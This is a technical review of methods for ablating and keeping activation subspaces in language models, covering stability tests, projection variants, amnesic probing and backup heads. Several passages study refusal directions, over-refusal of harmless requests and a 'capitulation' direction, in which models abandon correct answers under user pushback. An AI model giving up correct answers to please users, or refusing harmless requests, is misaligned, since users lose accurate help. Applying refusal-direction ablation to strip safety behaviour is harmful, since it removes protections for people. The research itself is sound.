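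One result suggests the largest changes may have little to do with the task. Chopra pushed the starting model's activations along the most disruptive components and recorded which entries in a learned dictionary of directions switched on or off. A language model then sorted the most affected entries by topic. At layer 22, 4 of 10 entries for the sentence task and 5 of 20 for the arithmetic task concerned computer code, which neither task involves. These counts are too small to support a firm conclusion. The labels also depend on the dictionary. In the tool-calling model, the share of unrelated trivia among the affected entries fell from 42.5 to 12 per cent as the dictionary grew from about 16,000 to 262,000 entries.

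The size of a weight change can also be a misleading guide to its effect on behaviour. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) compares two versions of a coding model that were trained with reinforcement learning to make different trade-offs between correct and efficient code. The squared weight difference was almost uniform across layers 2 to 63, and the ten largest singular values accounted for only 10 to 19 per cent of it within each layer. But combining layers from the two versions showed that layers 16 to 47 produced the whole shift in behaviour, with layers 24 to 31 accounting for roughly half of it. The first and last quarters of the network had almost no effect, although their weights had changed about as much.

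### Fitting on some inputs and testing on others

With one input, D has a single row, so one component explains all of the activation change. With n inputs, the changes span at most n directions, or n − 1 after centring. Suppose ten inputs change the activations by unrelated random amounts in 1,000 dimensions. Nine components explain 100 per cent of the centred variation across those ten inputs, but only about 0.9 per cent (9/1,000) of the change on an eleventh. Fitting and testing on the same inputs would therefore make random centred changes appear to lie entirely in nine dimensions.

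The researcher therefore needs to fit the subspace on some inputs and test it on others, and to choose the layer and rank without looking at the test inputs. Related inputs belong in the same group. Said and colleagues had four pairs of messages on each of 25 topics and kept each topic's pairs together, because a topic shared between groups would have made the directions look more reproducible than they were. Tokens from one text are also related. Chopra's 2,000 positions come from at most 100 texts, and for tool calling from only 13.

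### How stable directions are on half the data

A researcher can test whether a direction is reproducible by randomly splitting the inputs in half, fitting a direction to each half, and computing the cosine between the two, averaged over many splits. Said and colleagues did this with halves of 28 and 32 message pairs in four models. The average cosine was 0.74 to 0.87 for English, 0.59 to 0.76 for Hausa and 0.10 to 0.40 for Yoruba. Probes still classified the Yoruba messages above chance, with 62.5 per cent accuracy in the model whose cosine was 0.10, so a probe's accuracy is poor evidence that its direction is reproducible. Probe weights were also less stable than differences of means in all 23 comparisons, and the confidence interval for the gap excluded zero in 17 of them.

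The split-half cosine r also roughly indicates how much of the true direction an ablation misses. If the errors in the two halves are independent, a direction fitted on all the data has a squared cosine of about 2r/(1 + r) with the true direction, so removing it deletes that share of the true direction's squared length. The share is 85 per cent for r = 0.74 and 18 per cent for r = 0.10. In the second case the behaviour could easily survive the ablation, and the researcher might wrongly call it distributed. Said and colleagues use the same correction and warn that its assumptions may not hold for activations.

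Some published stability figures are higher because the samples overlap. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), directions computed from 100 pairs had a cosine above 0.9 with a reference computed from 500 pairs on most datasets, but the 100 pairs were part of the 500. Even if the data were pure noise, this overlap would give an average cosine of about √(100/500), or 0.45.

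*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) reports split-half cosines of 0.77 to 0.94 for refusal directions, depending on the groups compared. Within single categories of refusal, the cosines were 0.96 to 0.99, but these came from repeated samples of 32 prompts from small pools, and two such samples from a pool of 47 share at least 17 prompts. Directions from the training data had an average cosine of only 0.70 with one from a separate benchmark, so a stable split-half result does not show that a direction will carry over to new kinds of input.

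For subspaces of higher rank, the overlap formula replaces the cosine. Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026), in *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, refitted rank-2 subspaces for categories of refusal on random resamples of their data. The average overlap was 0.69 in Llama-3-8B, 0.40 in Gemma-2-9B and 0.33 in Mistral-7B, against about 0.0005 for random subspaces. They conclude that the subspaces are stable. The overlaps are far above chance, but an overlap of 0.33 means that removing one version of a subspace deletes only a third of another. They also measured this overlap after taking out the directions most closely tied to the choice between refusing and complying, but the subspaces they ablated still contained those directions.

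### Features that are not at right angles

Removing a subspace damages every feature that is not at right angles to it. If one feature points along (1, 0) and another along (0.6, 0.8), removing (1, 0) turns the second into (0, 0.8), which has lost 36 per cent of its squared length. In general, the fraction lost is the squared cosine of the angle between the feature and the removed direction. The keep-only test has the opposite problem, because keeping only (1, 0) also keeps 36 per cent of the second feature's squared length, which may be enough to sustain a behaviour that the second feature carries.

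If a model stores more features than it has dimensions, some of them must overlap, because a space of d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to each other. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) warn in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* that a subspace from principal components may therefore be shared with unrelated features. They studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks the length of a line of text. Removing the subspace had a large effect only where a line break came next, which suggests that few other features share it.

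Sharma and colleagues found much less selectivity. They scored five categories of refusal by the log-probability of refusing minus that of complying. In Llama-3-8B, removing one category's subspace changed its own score by 4.06 nats on average and the other categories' scores by 3.71, while removing a random subspace of the same rank changed the scores by 0.013. Results were similar in Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. Some of this spillover is expected, since every score measures the same choice between refusing and complying. Overlap between the subspaces predicted the side effects only loosely, with rank correlations between 0.16 and 0.46 in the three models. Overlap is symmetric, but the side effects often weren't. For example, removing category A's subspace could change B's score a great deal while removing B's hardly changed A's.

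### Right angles depend on the inner product

The projector UUᵀ uses the ordinary dot product, so whether removing one direction damages another depends on how the coordinates are scaled. For example, (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles, but doubling the first coordinate turns them into (2, 1) and (2, −1), whose dot product is 3. A layer that halves its weights on the first coordinate would compute exactly what it did before, yet removing one of these directions would now damage the other. Rotations don't cause this problem, because they preserve dot products. Real transformers normalise vectors by their length, so this rescaling would affect their computation, but that doesn't make the dot product the best guide to which directions later layers process separately.

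A more general inner product is aᵀMb, where the matrix M sets how much each kind of difference counts. Quemy compares three choices of M. With M = I, all differences in the activation count equally. With M = WᵀW, where W turns the final activation into raw scores for the next token, only differences in those scores count. The third choice weights differences by their effect on the model's probabilities.

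Whether it is better to choose dimensions by raw scores or by variance depends on the layer. Quemy kept 32 dimensions after GPT-2's last layer and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Choosing by raw scores gave 236 and choosing by variance gave 269, both far worse than the intact model's 29. At layer 6, with 64 dimensions, choosing by variance was better, with a perplexity of 130 against 264 for raw scores. This may be because the next layer takes layer 6's activations as input and can respond to directions that W ignores.

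Some erasure methods use an inner product defined by the covariance matrix C of the activations. They whiten the activations (transform them so that every direction has variance 1), project out the direction in that space, and transform back. The result is h − d(w·h)/(w·d), where w = C⁻¹d. This projection is oblique because it uses w to calculate how much to remove but subtracts that amount along d, whereas an orthogonal projection uses one direction for both.

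In the earlier example, h = (y + n, n) and d = (1, 0), and C⁻¹d is a multiple of (1, −1), the probe's direction. The amount to remove along d is therefore exactly y. Removing it leaves (n, n), which keeps the noise but not the label. The orthogonal projection gave (0, n), which removed both the label and the noise in the first entry.

The oblique version changes the activations less on average, but it can lengthen individual vectors. For example, when y = −1 and n = 1, h changes from (0, 1) to (1, 1). The squared lengths of the removed and remaining parts no longer add up to the squared length of h, which matters for controls matched on norm. The method also needs an estimate of C, which is unreliable when there are fewer inputs than dimensions.

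### How many dimensions a behaviour needs

Researchers often count dimensions by the number of components needed to explain a chosen share of the variance. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) uses a threshold of 80 per cent and finds that mistaken refusals of harmless requests need substantially more components than refusals of harmful ones. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) applies a 70 per cent threshold to the average activations of several hundred roles that a model can play, and finds 4 to 19 components, depending on the model. Both counts depend on the threshold, and neither shows how many directions someone would have to remove to change the behaviour.

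A single direction can predict a quantity well even when the model represents that quantity in several dimensions. In Gurnee and colleagues' work on line lengths, a linear probe predicted the number of characters in the current line with an R² of 0.985, where 1 would be perfect. But when they averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150, the averages lay along a curve, and capturing 95 per cent of their variance took six components.

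Counting the dimensions needed to control a behaviour comes closer to answering the question about behaviour. In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) say that a behaviour needs t dimensions if control over it improves up to rank t and then levels off, both when they add the directions and when they remove them. They tested ranks 1, 2, 3 and 5 in two models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters. Refusal that comes from safety training needed one dimension. Refusal in general contexts, such as when an instruction tells the model to decline everything, was still not reliably controlled at rank 5.

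The "more than five" result applies to the three ways Wang and colleagues built their subspaces, and another method might need fewer. In the smaller model, removing the higher-rank subspaces also made the answers incoherent, so the failure there partly reflects general damage.

A behaviour that needs only one dimension can be localised to one direction even though many others may work just as well. Wang and colleagues found that distinct single directions gave comparable control over safety refusal. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, reports that Wollschläger and colleagues used gradient-based searches and found cones of refusal directions, in which every direction can control refusal.

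Adding a direction and removing it can also lead to different conclusions about how many components a behaviour has. Joad and colleagues found a separate direction for each of 11 categories of refusal, with typical cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 between them. Adding any of these directions raised refusals of harmful and harmless requests in nearly the same way, which suggests one shared control. But removing a safety direction left refusal rates of roughly 0.3 to 0.5 for requests that were vague or beyond the model's abilities, so by that test refusal has more than one component.

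Sharma and colleagues chose the rank by weighing the intended effect against the side effects. In one layer of Gemma-2-9B, removing subspaces of rank 1, 2 and 3 changed the target category's refusal score by 2.1, 4.3 and 4.2 nats, and the other categories' scores by 1.2, 3.8 and 5.1 nats. The third direction only added side effects, so they chose rank 2. Rank 1 had a smaller effect on the target but was more selective, so a researcher who cares most about selectivity could reasonably choose it.

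Quemy's counts for general abilities are much higher. In six models, the final layer needed 70 to 90 per cent of its dimensions to keep perplexity within 5 per cent of the intact model's. By contrast, a few coordinates were enough to estimate the uncertainty of GPT-2's next-token prediction. Keeping only a low-rank subspace will therefore ruin ordinary text prediction in such models, even if that subspace carries the whole fine-tuned behaviour.

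## Removing the subspace and checking that the removal worked

Replacing h by (I − P)h takes one line of code, but the result depends on which vector the researcher edits, which layers and token positions they edit it at, and what value the edit leaves in the subspace. The researcher also has to check that the edit removed what the claim is about.

### Carrying out the removal

The edit has to act on the same vector the subspace came from. If the directions come from the residual stream after block 12, the projection belongs there too, before any normalisation. Software libraries make this easy to get wrong. In Mamba, a type of network that carries a running state along the text instead of using attention, each block returns its own output and the incoming stream separately, and the stream after the block is their sum. A researcher who stores only the incoming stream has the vector from one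 block earlier. In Jiang's work with Mamba, the streams before and after a block differed by 31 per cent of their length in the middle of the network and by more than 90 per cent at its ends. In Pythia, a family of small research transformers, the last entry in the library's list of hidden states has already passed through the final normalisation, so a probe trained on that entry uses a different vector from the one changed by editing the last block's output.

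Editing one layer may not be enough, because later layers can write the component back. In the first section, removing u = (0.6, 0.8, 0) turned the activation (2, 1, 3) into (0.8, −0.6, 3). Suppose the next layer recomputes the same quantity from earlier tokens and adds 1.5u = (0.9, 1.2, 0). The activation becomes (1.7, 0.6, 3), with a component of 1.5 along u, three quarters of the original 2.

This is why Jalal-Kamali edited all 80 layers of Llama. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) applies the projection at every layer and every token position. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (Aamir and Bin Adil, 2026) applies it at the input of every block, between attention and the MLP, and at the output. The MLP then cannot use anything that attention wrote along the direction. Applying the weight projection W → (I − P)W from the first section to every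 matrix that writes to the residual stream has the same effect. However, further training can rebuild the direction, as a later section explains.

Projecting out a direction at every layer loses information about where the behaviour arises, and also removes whatever else the direction represents in other layers. Editing a single layer avoids both problems, but the result then depends heavily on the choice of layer. Jiang fine-tuned a 24-layer Mamba model to track how deeply each bracket in a string is nested. The probe was most accurate at layer 23, the last, but when its direction was removed there, the model lost only 0.7 per cent of its accuracy above chance, compared with 46 per cent at layer 19. In smaller models, probes scored 1.000 at several consecutive layers, so the layer picked as best was layer 2 in some training runs and layer 3 in others. Removing the direction caused a loss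 of 12 to 14 per cent at one of these layers and none at the other. Jiang therefore uses the shallowest layer whose probe accuracy is within half a percentage point of the maximum.

Token positions matter too. An edit at the last token alone, like that of Jain and colleagues, leaves information in place at earlier tokens, and attention can still fetch it from there.

Projection also sets the component along u to zero, which may be far from any value the model normally produces. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) illustrates the problem by putting different kinds of ablation on one scale. Suppose a neuron takes the value 10 on a true statement and 6 on a matching false one, so that 8 is neutral between them. Setting the neuron to 6 on the true statement gives it the value for "false", 2 below neutral, while setting it to 0 puts it 8 below neutral. Zeroing therefore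 pushes both statements strongly towards "false" instead of deleting the information. The same can happen to a component along a projected direction. Researchers can avoid most of the problem by using h − P(h − μ), which replaces the component with its average.

### Refitting the probe

Jiang tested whether removing a probe's direction removes the information the probe reads. The main experiments used four-layer networks with 128 dimensions and three tasks. Parity is the odd-or-even task from the second section. In S₃, the model tracks the order of three objects through swaps and rotations, which gives six possible answers. In Dyck-2, it reports the nesting depth in a string with two types of bracket. For each task, Jiang trained a transformer, two state-space models (Mamba and Mamba-2) and two older recurrent networks (LSTM and GRU), four times each. In every network, Jiang projected out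 a probe's direction, measured the model's accuracy, and trained a new probe on the edited activations.

The new probes did as well as the old ones. In Mamba on Parity, probe accuracy went from 0.987 to 0.988, and in the transformer on Dyck-2 it stayed at 1.000. Removing one direction left probe accuracy within 0.02 of its starting value in 58 of 60 trained networks. Probes still recovered when Jiang deleted every direction the original probe used, ten in the bracket task.

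The two-number example h = (y, y) from the second section shows why. A new probe can read the copy that the first one missed, whether or not the later layers read it. On Dyck-2, the transformer lost close to a third of its accuracy after the removal, compared with at most 4.9 per cent on Parity and S₃. The information was still there in both cases, so neither loss shows whether the model needs it. The low figures are somewhat uncertain, though, because an appendix gives one-direction losses on Parity of 19 per cent for Mamba and 32 per cent for the transformer.

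Jiang concludes that ablating one direction is not a test of necessity. That is right if the claim is about a piece of information, such as the parity of the string. But the localised account is usually a claim about a particular subspace, and if a behaviour survives the removal of that subspace, the subspace isn't necessary, regardless of what a new probe finds. Researchers do need to refit the probe to check that the information is gone before concluding that the model doesn't use it or that the behaviour must be distributed.

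### Erasing until no probe works

Jiang next used iterative nullspace projection, which Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in 2020. This method deletes one probe's direction after another until no new probe does better than guessing. The deleted directions together form the subspace to remove from the running model.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) had already combined this procedure with a test of behaviour in *Amnesic Probing*. They erased one grammatical property at a time from BERT, a 768-dimensional model that predicts words from their context, and stopped when the probe's accuracy was within one percentage point of always guessing the most common label. The table gives BERT's accuracy at predicting words, which was 94 per cent before any removal.

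| Erased property | Directions removed | Accuracy after erasure | After removing as many random directions | After erasure, with the label supplied again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% | 73.8% |
| Detailed part of speech | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% | 92.7% |
| Broad part of speech | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% | 97.3% |
| Type of name | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% | 96.1% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% | 97.0% |
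| End of a phrase | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% | 96.9% |

A probe could find the start of a phrase with 85 per cent accuracy, compared with 59 per cent for always guessing the most common label, yet erasing this information did not harm the model. A probe's accuracy on a property is therefore poor evidence that the model uses that property at that layer. We can conclude much less from the row for grammatical relations, because deleting 738 of 768 dimensions ruins the model whichever directions are deleted.

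The last column checks whether the erasure removed more than the property. Elazar and colleagues gave the model the correct label again and retrained its output stage. Accuracy recovered in every row except grammatical relations, where the erasure must have removed other information too. The retraining alone adds 3 to 4 points, so a score slightly above 94 per cent is not surprising. *Understanding AI from the Inside* says the method assumes that some procedure can remove the property's information without removing anything else, and this check tests that assumption.

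Jiang's table of erasure results reports each loss in accuracy as a share of the original accuracy above chance. If guessing gives 0.50, for example, a fall from 0.99 to 0.55 is a loss of 0.44/0.49, or 90 per cent.

| Network | Parity | S₃ | Dyck-2, first 32 directions | Dyck-2, 32 random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 94.5% | 96.8% | 82.9% | 3.8% |
| Mamba | 46.4% | 97.4% | 56.4% | 3.2% |
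| Mamba-2 | 97.2% | 98.1% | 67.2% | 1.0% |
| LSTM | 96.5% | 92.5% | 57.1% | 28.1% |
| GRU | 77.9% | 85.3% | 72.6% | 14.0% |

On Parity and S₃, deleting random subspaces of the same size did little damage (see the second section). On Dyck-2, the erasure always removed 100 of the 128 directions, the most Jiang allowed, and deleting 100 random directions lowered performance by 31 to 64 per cent. Jiang therefore compares erasure with random deletion at 32 directions, where the evidence is strong for the transformer and the Mamba models and weaker for the recurrent networks.

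The evidence from larger pretrained models is less complete. On Parity, erasure reduced performance by 71 per cent in Pythia-160M and 89 per cent in Mamba-130M, compared with 2.4 and 1.3 per cent for random subspaces. But most of the erasures in these models were incomplete (see the second section), and the results varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 35 points for Pythia. The method also erases only what a linear probe can detect, so a non-linear code can survive it. Jiang cites work in which blocking one non-linear classifier did not block a different one.

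For one training run of the small Mamba on Parity, Jiang removed 23 directions at the last of the four layers. A new probe then scored 0.514, where chance is 0.5, but the model solved the task as well as before. It seems more likely that the new probe missed something the output layer could read, although a non-linear code could also explain the result. After the last layer, a standard model has only a normalisation step and a linear output layer, which together are close to a linear classifier.

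The number of directions that the iteration removes is a poor measure of how many directions a behaviour uses. In h = (y, y), the average activations for the two values of y differ along (1, 1), and removing that single direction leaves (0, 0). For any two-valued label, removing the difference of means makes the average activation equal in both groups. Any linear score then has the same average in both, and a probe trained in the usual way has the lowest loss when it ignores the activations. Jiang's counts on Parity, a two-valued label, were high because each probe found only part of the signal, so they are not evidence for the distributed account.

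*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) also finds that iterative nullspace projection makes random changes to the activations as it removes the target. Removing the difference of means, or using LEACE, which uses the whitening described in the previous section, was more targeted. Either seems a better default for a behaviour with two outcomes, with a probe refitted afterwards to confirm that the removal worked.

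### Comparing the outputs

Applying a projection while the model runs requires software that can alter activations, which may behave differently from the software normally used to generate text. Aamir and Bin Adil found that Llama-3.1-8B got stuck in repetition in 13 per cent of answers with software that can alter activations and in fewer than 1 per cent with the usual kind. They also found that switching from 32-bit to 16-bit arithmetic changed the label of about one answer in ten. These differences are larger than many ablation effects, so the runs with and without the ablation need the same software and precision.

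In Jalal-Kamali's experiment, Llama often answered mildly unkind requests with a clarifying question instead of doing what the user asked. Jalal-Kamali computed a difference-of-means direction from 50 requests, tested its removal on another 50, and then swapped the halves. Clarifying questions fell in both halves, by the amounts given in the first section. Removing a random direction instead changed the number of clarifying questions from 21 to 19 in the first half and left it at 23 in the second.

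The random control is informative only if removing the random direction changes the model's output. Jalal-Kamali therefore compared the texts and found that the removal had changed the wording of 42 of 50 answers in one half and 44 of 50 in the other, but had left the behaviour almost unchanged.

Comparing the same requests in both runs makes the test more sensitive. In the first half, 14 requests stopped producing a clarifying question and 2 started, so the count fell from 21 to 9. If the removal had no systematic effect, each of these 16 changes would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 14 to 2 would occur with probability 0.004. This calculation is McNemar's test, which ignores requests whose label did not change. In the second half, all 18 changes were in the same direction.

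Aamir and Bin Adil studied capitulation, in which a model answers a factual question correctly and then gives up that answer because the user objects. For each model they computed a direction from questions that had produced both capitulations and refusals to capitulate, and accepted it only if it separated the two with an AUROC of at least 0.70. (AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen capitulation scores higher than a randomly chosen refusal to capitulate, so 0.5 is chance.) Removing the direction can also change the first answer, so they compared only questions that the model first answered correctly both with and without the ablation.

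| Model | AUROC | Change in capitulation after removal | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.632, rejected | −2.1 points | −5.9 to +2.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.710, accepted | +1.4 points | −2.0 to +4.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.778, accepted | −4.8 points | −8.3 to −1.2 |

Capitulation in Qwen2.5-7B fell from 17.8 to 13.0 per cent, a drop of about a quarter. Aamir and Bin Adil use the rejected direction as a negative control. If removing it had changed the behaviour, the projection itself might have been damaging the model generally. They conclude that how clearly a direction passes the threshold predicts whether removing it changes the behaviour.

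The control supports this less well than they suggest. The interval for Qwen2.5-1.5B includes a fall of 4.8 points, so the data don't show that its result differs from the larger model's. The rejected direction also comes from a different model, so removing it doesn't show that removing an arbitrary direction from Qwen2.5-7B would be harmless. The Llama result is more informative because its interval excludes a 4.8-point fall. Three models are too few to establish a relationship between AUROC and causal effect. A stronger design would remove a rejected direction from Qwen2.5-7B itself.

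The ablation could also have reduced capitulation by making the model evasive, since a model that declines to commit to any answer does not switch to a wrong one. Aamir and Bin Adil counted evasive answers separately and found that they fell slightly, from 2.0 to 1.5 per cent, so evasion does not explain the result. A researcher should also measure behaviours that the removal is supposed to leave unchanged. In Sharma and colleagues' refusal experiments on Llama-3-8B, the most affected of the other categories changed by 4.61 nats on average, more than the target's 4.06, and a test of the target alone would have missed this.

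### When other parts of the network compensate

A behaviour may survive the ablation even when a new probe finds nothing and the edit clearly changed the output. The subspace is then not necessary for the behaviour, but it may still contribute substantially to it in the intact model.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured how large this gap can be in GPT-2 small, using the sentences about Mary and John from the second section. Three attention heads help to write the correct name to the output. In the intact model, the correct name's raw score exceeds the wrong one's by 2.57. Removing all three heads lowers this margin only to 2.29, which suggests that they account for 11 per cent of it. But when the three were missing, the direct contribution of eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Also holding these eight at their outputs from the intact model lowered the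 margin by a further 0.57, bringing the total loss to a third of the original margin.

They found such backups by measuring the effect of removing each head, both in the intact model and with the three main heads already removed, and ranking the heads by how much the effect grew. This ranked a known backup above another head 94 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the best method that used only the intact model. The figure fell to about 40 per cent when they first removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, so the backups were specific to the three main heads. A researcher could do the same with directions by removing the subspace and testing which directions in the complement become more important.

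Ahmad and colleagues offer a different explanation of compensation. They asked four models whether statements were true and found one or two neurons in each that carried just over half of the effect on the verdict. Other neurons opposed the verdict in the intact model. One in Gemma-2-9B contributed −2.1 to the correct answer's margin, and this rose to +3.9 as they weakened and then reversed the signal in the main neurons. Over the normal range of activations, 68 of the 81 directions they tested responded roughly in proportion to the signal, and 52 of those pushed against it. Removing the main neurons therefore also weakens this opposition, which can look like a backup switching on. The backup heads in GPT-2 were also active before the removal, although their direct contribution was positive.

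On either explanation, the measured drop is the net loss to the whole model, which can be much smaller than what the subspace contributes. A null result still refutes the claim that removing the subspace removes the behaviour, but it is weak evidence for the distributed account, because another equally small subspace may have taken over. Holding suspected backups at the outputs they had before the ablation can reveal the subspace's contribution, but only if the researcher holds few parts fixed. Later layers normally pass on what the subspace writes, so holding all of them fixed would also hide the real damage.

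Finding the backups is harder outside the well-studied name task. Gong and colleagues compared their ranking with direct measurements of compensation in twelve further tests, covering four kinds of attention head. The ranking and the measurements agreed in direction in eleven tests, but their average rank correlation was only 0.12. A search that finds no backup is therefore poor evidence that none exists.

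## Keeping only the subspace

The keep-only test largely avoids the problem of backups because it deletes everything outside the subspace, including the information a backup would use. If the behaviour survives, the subspace and the later layers are enough to produce it.

### Carrying out the test

The researcher fits U on one set of inputs and chooses a reference activation μ, usually an average. On new inputs, the model runs as usual up to the chosen layer, where the researcher replaces the activation h at every token position with Ph or a centred version of it. The remaining layers then run, and the researcher scores the output. To make the score easier to interpret, the researcher also does one run that replaces h with μ, keeping nothing, and another that keeps a random subspace of the same rank.

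In a standard transformer, later layers receive information from earlier ones only through the residual stream. A keep-only edit of rank k therefore reduces everything the model has computed so far to k numbers per token. With rank 2 and a 60-token prompt, 120 numbers get through, and later attention layers can combine them, so a low-rank edit can still pass on a lot of information.

The test is harsher than removal because it deletes nearly the whole stream, including whatever the model uses to follow the question and format its answer. *Variance Is Not Importance* reports how much this kind of projection damages ordinary text prediction in GPT-2. Keeping the 256 of 768 directions with the greatest variance preserved about 99.9 per cent of the variance but raised perplexity from 47 to 145. Perplexity was 524 with 64 directions and 3,441 with 8. These figures cover blocks 3 to 8, so some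 of the damage may have built up from one block to the next.

The behaviour's survival is therefore good evidence that the subspace is sufficient, but its disappearance is only weak evidence against this. Suppose fine-tuning teaches a model to add a warning to medical answers, and one direction carries the whole change. Keeping only that direction could still remove the warning, because the model could no longer tell that the question is medical.

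### Zero or a mean

An activation can be split into an average and a deviation from it, h = μ + (h − μ). Replacing part of an activation by zero deletes both pieces of that part, while replacing it by its mean deletes only the deviation. Rearranging the centred formula from the first section gives

h → μ + UUᵀ(h − μ) = UUᵀh + (I − UUᵀ)μ.

The part of μ inside the subspace cancels out, so the choice of μ matters only outside it. The edit tests different claims depending on the reference value.

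| Value outside the subspace | Edited activation | What survival would show |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Ph | The subspace is enough when later layers receive nothing else |
| Average activation | μ + P(h − μ) | Variation inside the subspace is enough, given a typical background |
| Starting model's activation h₀ on the same input | h₀ + P(h − h₀) | The part of the fine-tuning change inside the subspace is enough |

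The version in the last row suits fine-tuning best, because it deletes only what fine-tuning changed outside the subspace and leaves the model able to process its input. The researcher still has to choose whether to run the result through the later layers of the fine-tuned model or those of the starting model. Using the starting model's layers tests whether the change up to that point is enough to produce the behaviour without any later changes to the weights.

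*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero has no special status for a network. It lists alternatives including the average, the value from a contrasting input, and a constant chosen to do the least damage. But an average isn't always better. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads that appear when models learn to reason, found that practical forms of mean replacement often barely distinguished one group of heads from another. The study used zero instead, and took a large effect only as evidence that the model depends on the heads under complete removal.

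Where possible, it is worth testing more than one kind of replacement value. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) does this when ablating neurons in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, using zeros, averages and values from contrasting inputs. With averages, ablating the 0.1 per cent of neurons most strongly tied to one kind of task lowered accuracy on those tasks by 6.2 percentage points and on other tasks by 0.6.

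A single average over all tokens can also be a poor substitute. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports that one direction in the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B holds 97 per cent of the variance, but only 3 per cent when the first token is left out. The very large values occur mainly at that token, so an overall average is too small there and too large everywhere else. A keep-only test that centres on this average can therefore break the model for a reason unrelated to the behaviour. Using a separate average for each token position should reduce the problem in Llama, but perhaps not in Qwen-2.5-7B, where the main direction still holds 99.7 per cent of the variance without the first token.

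### How the reference can carry the behaviour

The choice of μ can also make the test too easy to pass. Suppose fine-tuning raises the third entry of every activation from 1 to 3, and the later layers show the new behaviour whenever that entry is above 2. A researcher wrongly suspects that the direction u = (0.6, 0.8, 0) carries the behaviour, and keeps only the component along u. For h = (2, 1, 3), an average of (1, 0, 3) taken from the fine-tuned model gives (1.84, 1.12, 3), and the behaviour survives. An average of (1, 0, 1) taken from the starting model gives (1.84, 1.12, 1), and the behaviour disappears, which correctly shows that u does not carry it.

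Averaging over neutral text doesn't solve this problem if fine-tuning shifts activations on neutral text too. Replacing h with μ alone reveals the problem, because the behaviour then appears even though the edit keeps nothing from the input.

A constant activation can score no better than 50 per cent on a task where half the correct answers are "yes" and half are "no". Many fine-tuned behaviours lack this protection because researchers measure how often they occur. For example, a constant μ that makes the model refuse every request would give a perfect refusal rate.

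### A two-dimensional subspace for logic

*Logical subspace in LLMs* (September 2026) uses the centred test as its main method. The two researchers call the smallest subspace that preserves a task its minimal viable subspace. They looked for one in Qwen3-8B (36 layers, 4,096 dimensions) and Gemma-4-12B (48 layers, 3,840 dimensions).

The task was to judge whether a short argument is valid. For example, "if the lamp is old, it is green; the lamp is green; so the lamp is old" is invalid. The 10,720 arguments covered four forms, two valid and two invalid, in 14 styles of wording, and half used invented words. Exactly half of the arguments were valid, so a constant activation could not have passed.

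For each layer and rank, the researchers searched for U by gradient descent. They adjusted an unconstrained matrix V with k columns and, at every step, converted its columns into k orthonormal directions. They minimised the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the intact and edited models' next-token probabilities at the end of the prompt. The search therefore favoured subspaces that reproduced the model's own answers, whether or not they were right. Each search took 1,600 steps with 16 prompts per step, and the average μ came from neutral text that appeared in none of the tasks.

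They repeated the search over a range of ranks at 15 depths and measured how much of the accuracy above chance each subspace preserved. The rank needed fell with depth. Keeping only a rank-2 subspace at layer 22 of Qwen3-8B, or a rank-1 subspace at layer 21 of Gemma-4-12B, preserved nearly all of the accuracy, and removing that subspace reduced accuracy to about chance. Both results held for styles of wording and invented words that the search had not used.

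The control tasks included factual questions, recalling words from a list, naming the ink colour of a colour word, one-digit multiplication, and telling English sentences from strings of made-up words. Removing the subspace left factual knowledge, word recall, colour naming and arithmetic essentially unchanged, and hardly affected the prediction of ordinary text. Keeping only the subspace pushed these tasks to chance or below. (A score below chance is possible because any reply outside the permitted labels counted as wrong.)

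The removal results are much better evidence of specificity than the keep-only results. The researchers optimised the subspace for logic alone, so keeping it and deleting nearly every other direction was bound to hurt other tasks. Removing the subspace could also have affected those tasks, but it generally did not. One exception was a task with several steps of deduction about invented categories, where both removing the subspace and keeping only the subspace affected performance.

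A low rank is also less surprising for this task because each question has two possible answers, so one number is enough to carry the model's verdict once it has reached one. In Qwen3-8B, probes could decode validity almost perfectly by layer 21, one layer before the rank-2 result, and the activations inside that subspace separate valid from invalid arguments. The subspace may therefore hold the conclusion of earlier, higher-rank computations. This explanation fits Gemma less well, because probes reached that level only at layer 24, after the layer of the rank-1 result, and the activations cluster by type of argument.

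The search gives only an upper bound on the rank needed, because it can miss smaller solutions. It can also fail entirely. In Qwen3-8B, one coordinate holds 99.98 per cent of the variance from layer 6 onwards, and between layers 6 and 14 the search stalled at every rank tested. The divergence stayed near 0.69, the value for an edited model that guesses evenly between two answers. When the researchers forced the subspace to include two of the largest coordinates, counting them towards the rank, the divergence at layer 6 fell from about 0.67 to 0.0034. Without that fix, the failure could have looked like evidence that logic is distributed in those layers.

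The researchers did not run the same search on other two-answer tasks, so it is unclear how unusual a rank-1 or rank-2 solution is when the search optimises for the keep-only result. They also studied finished models and did not trace the ability to any stage of training. A study of fine-tuning would need to run the test on the starting model too, to see whether the subspace already had the same effect there.

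### When the subspace is most of the space

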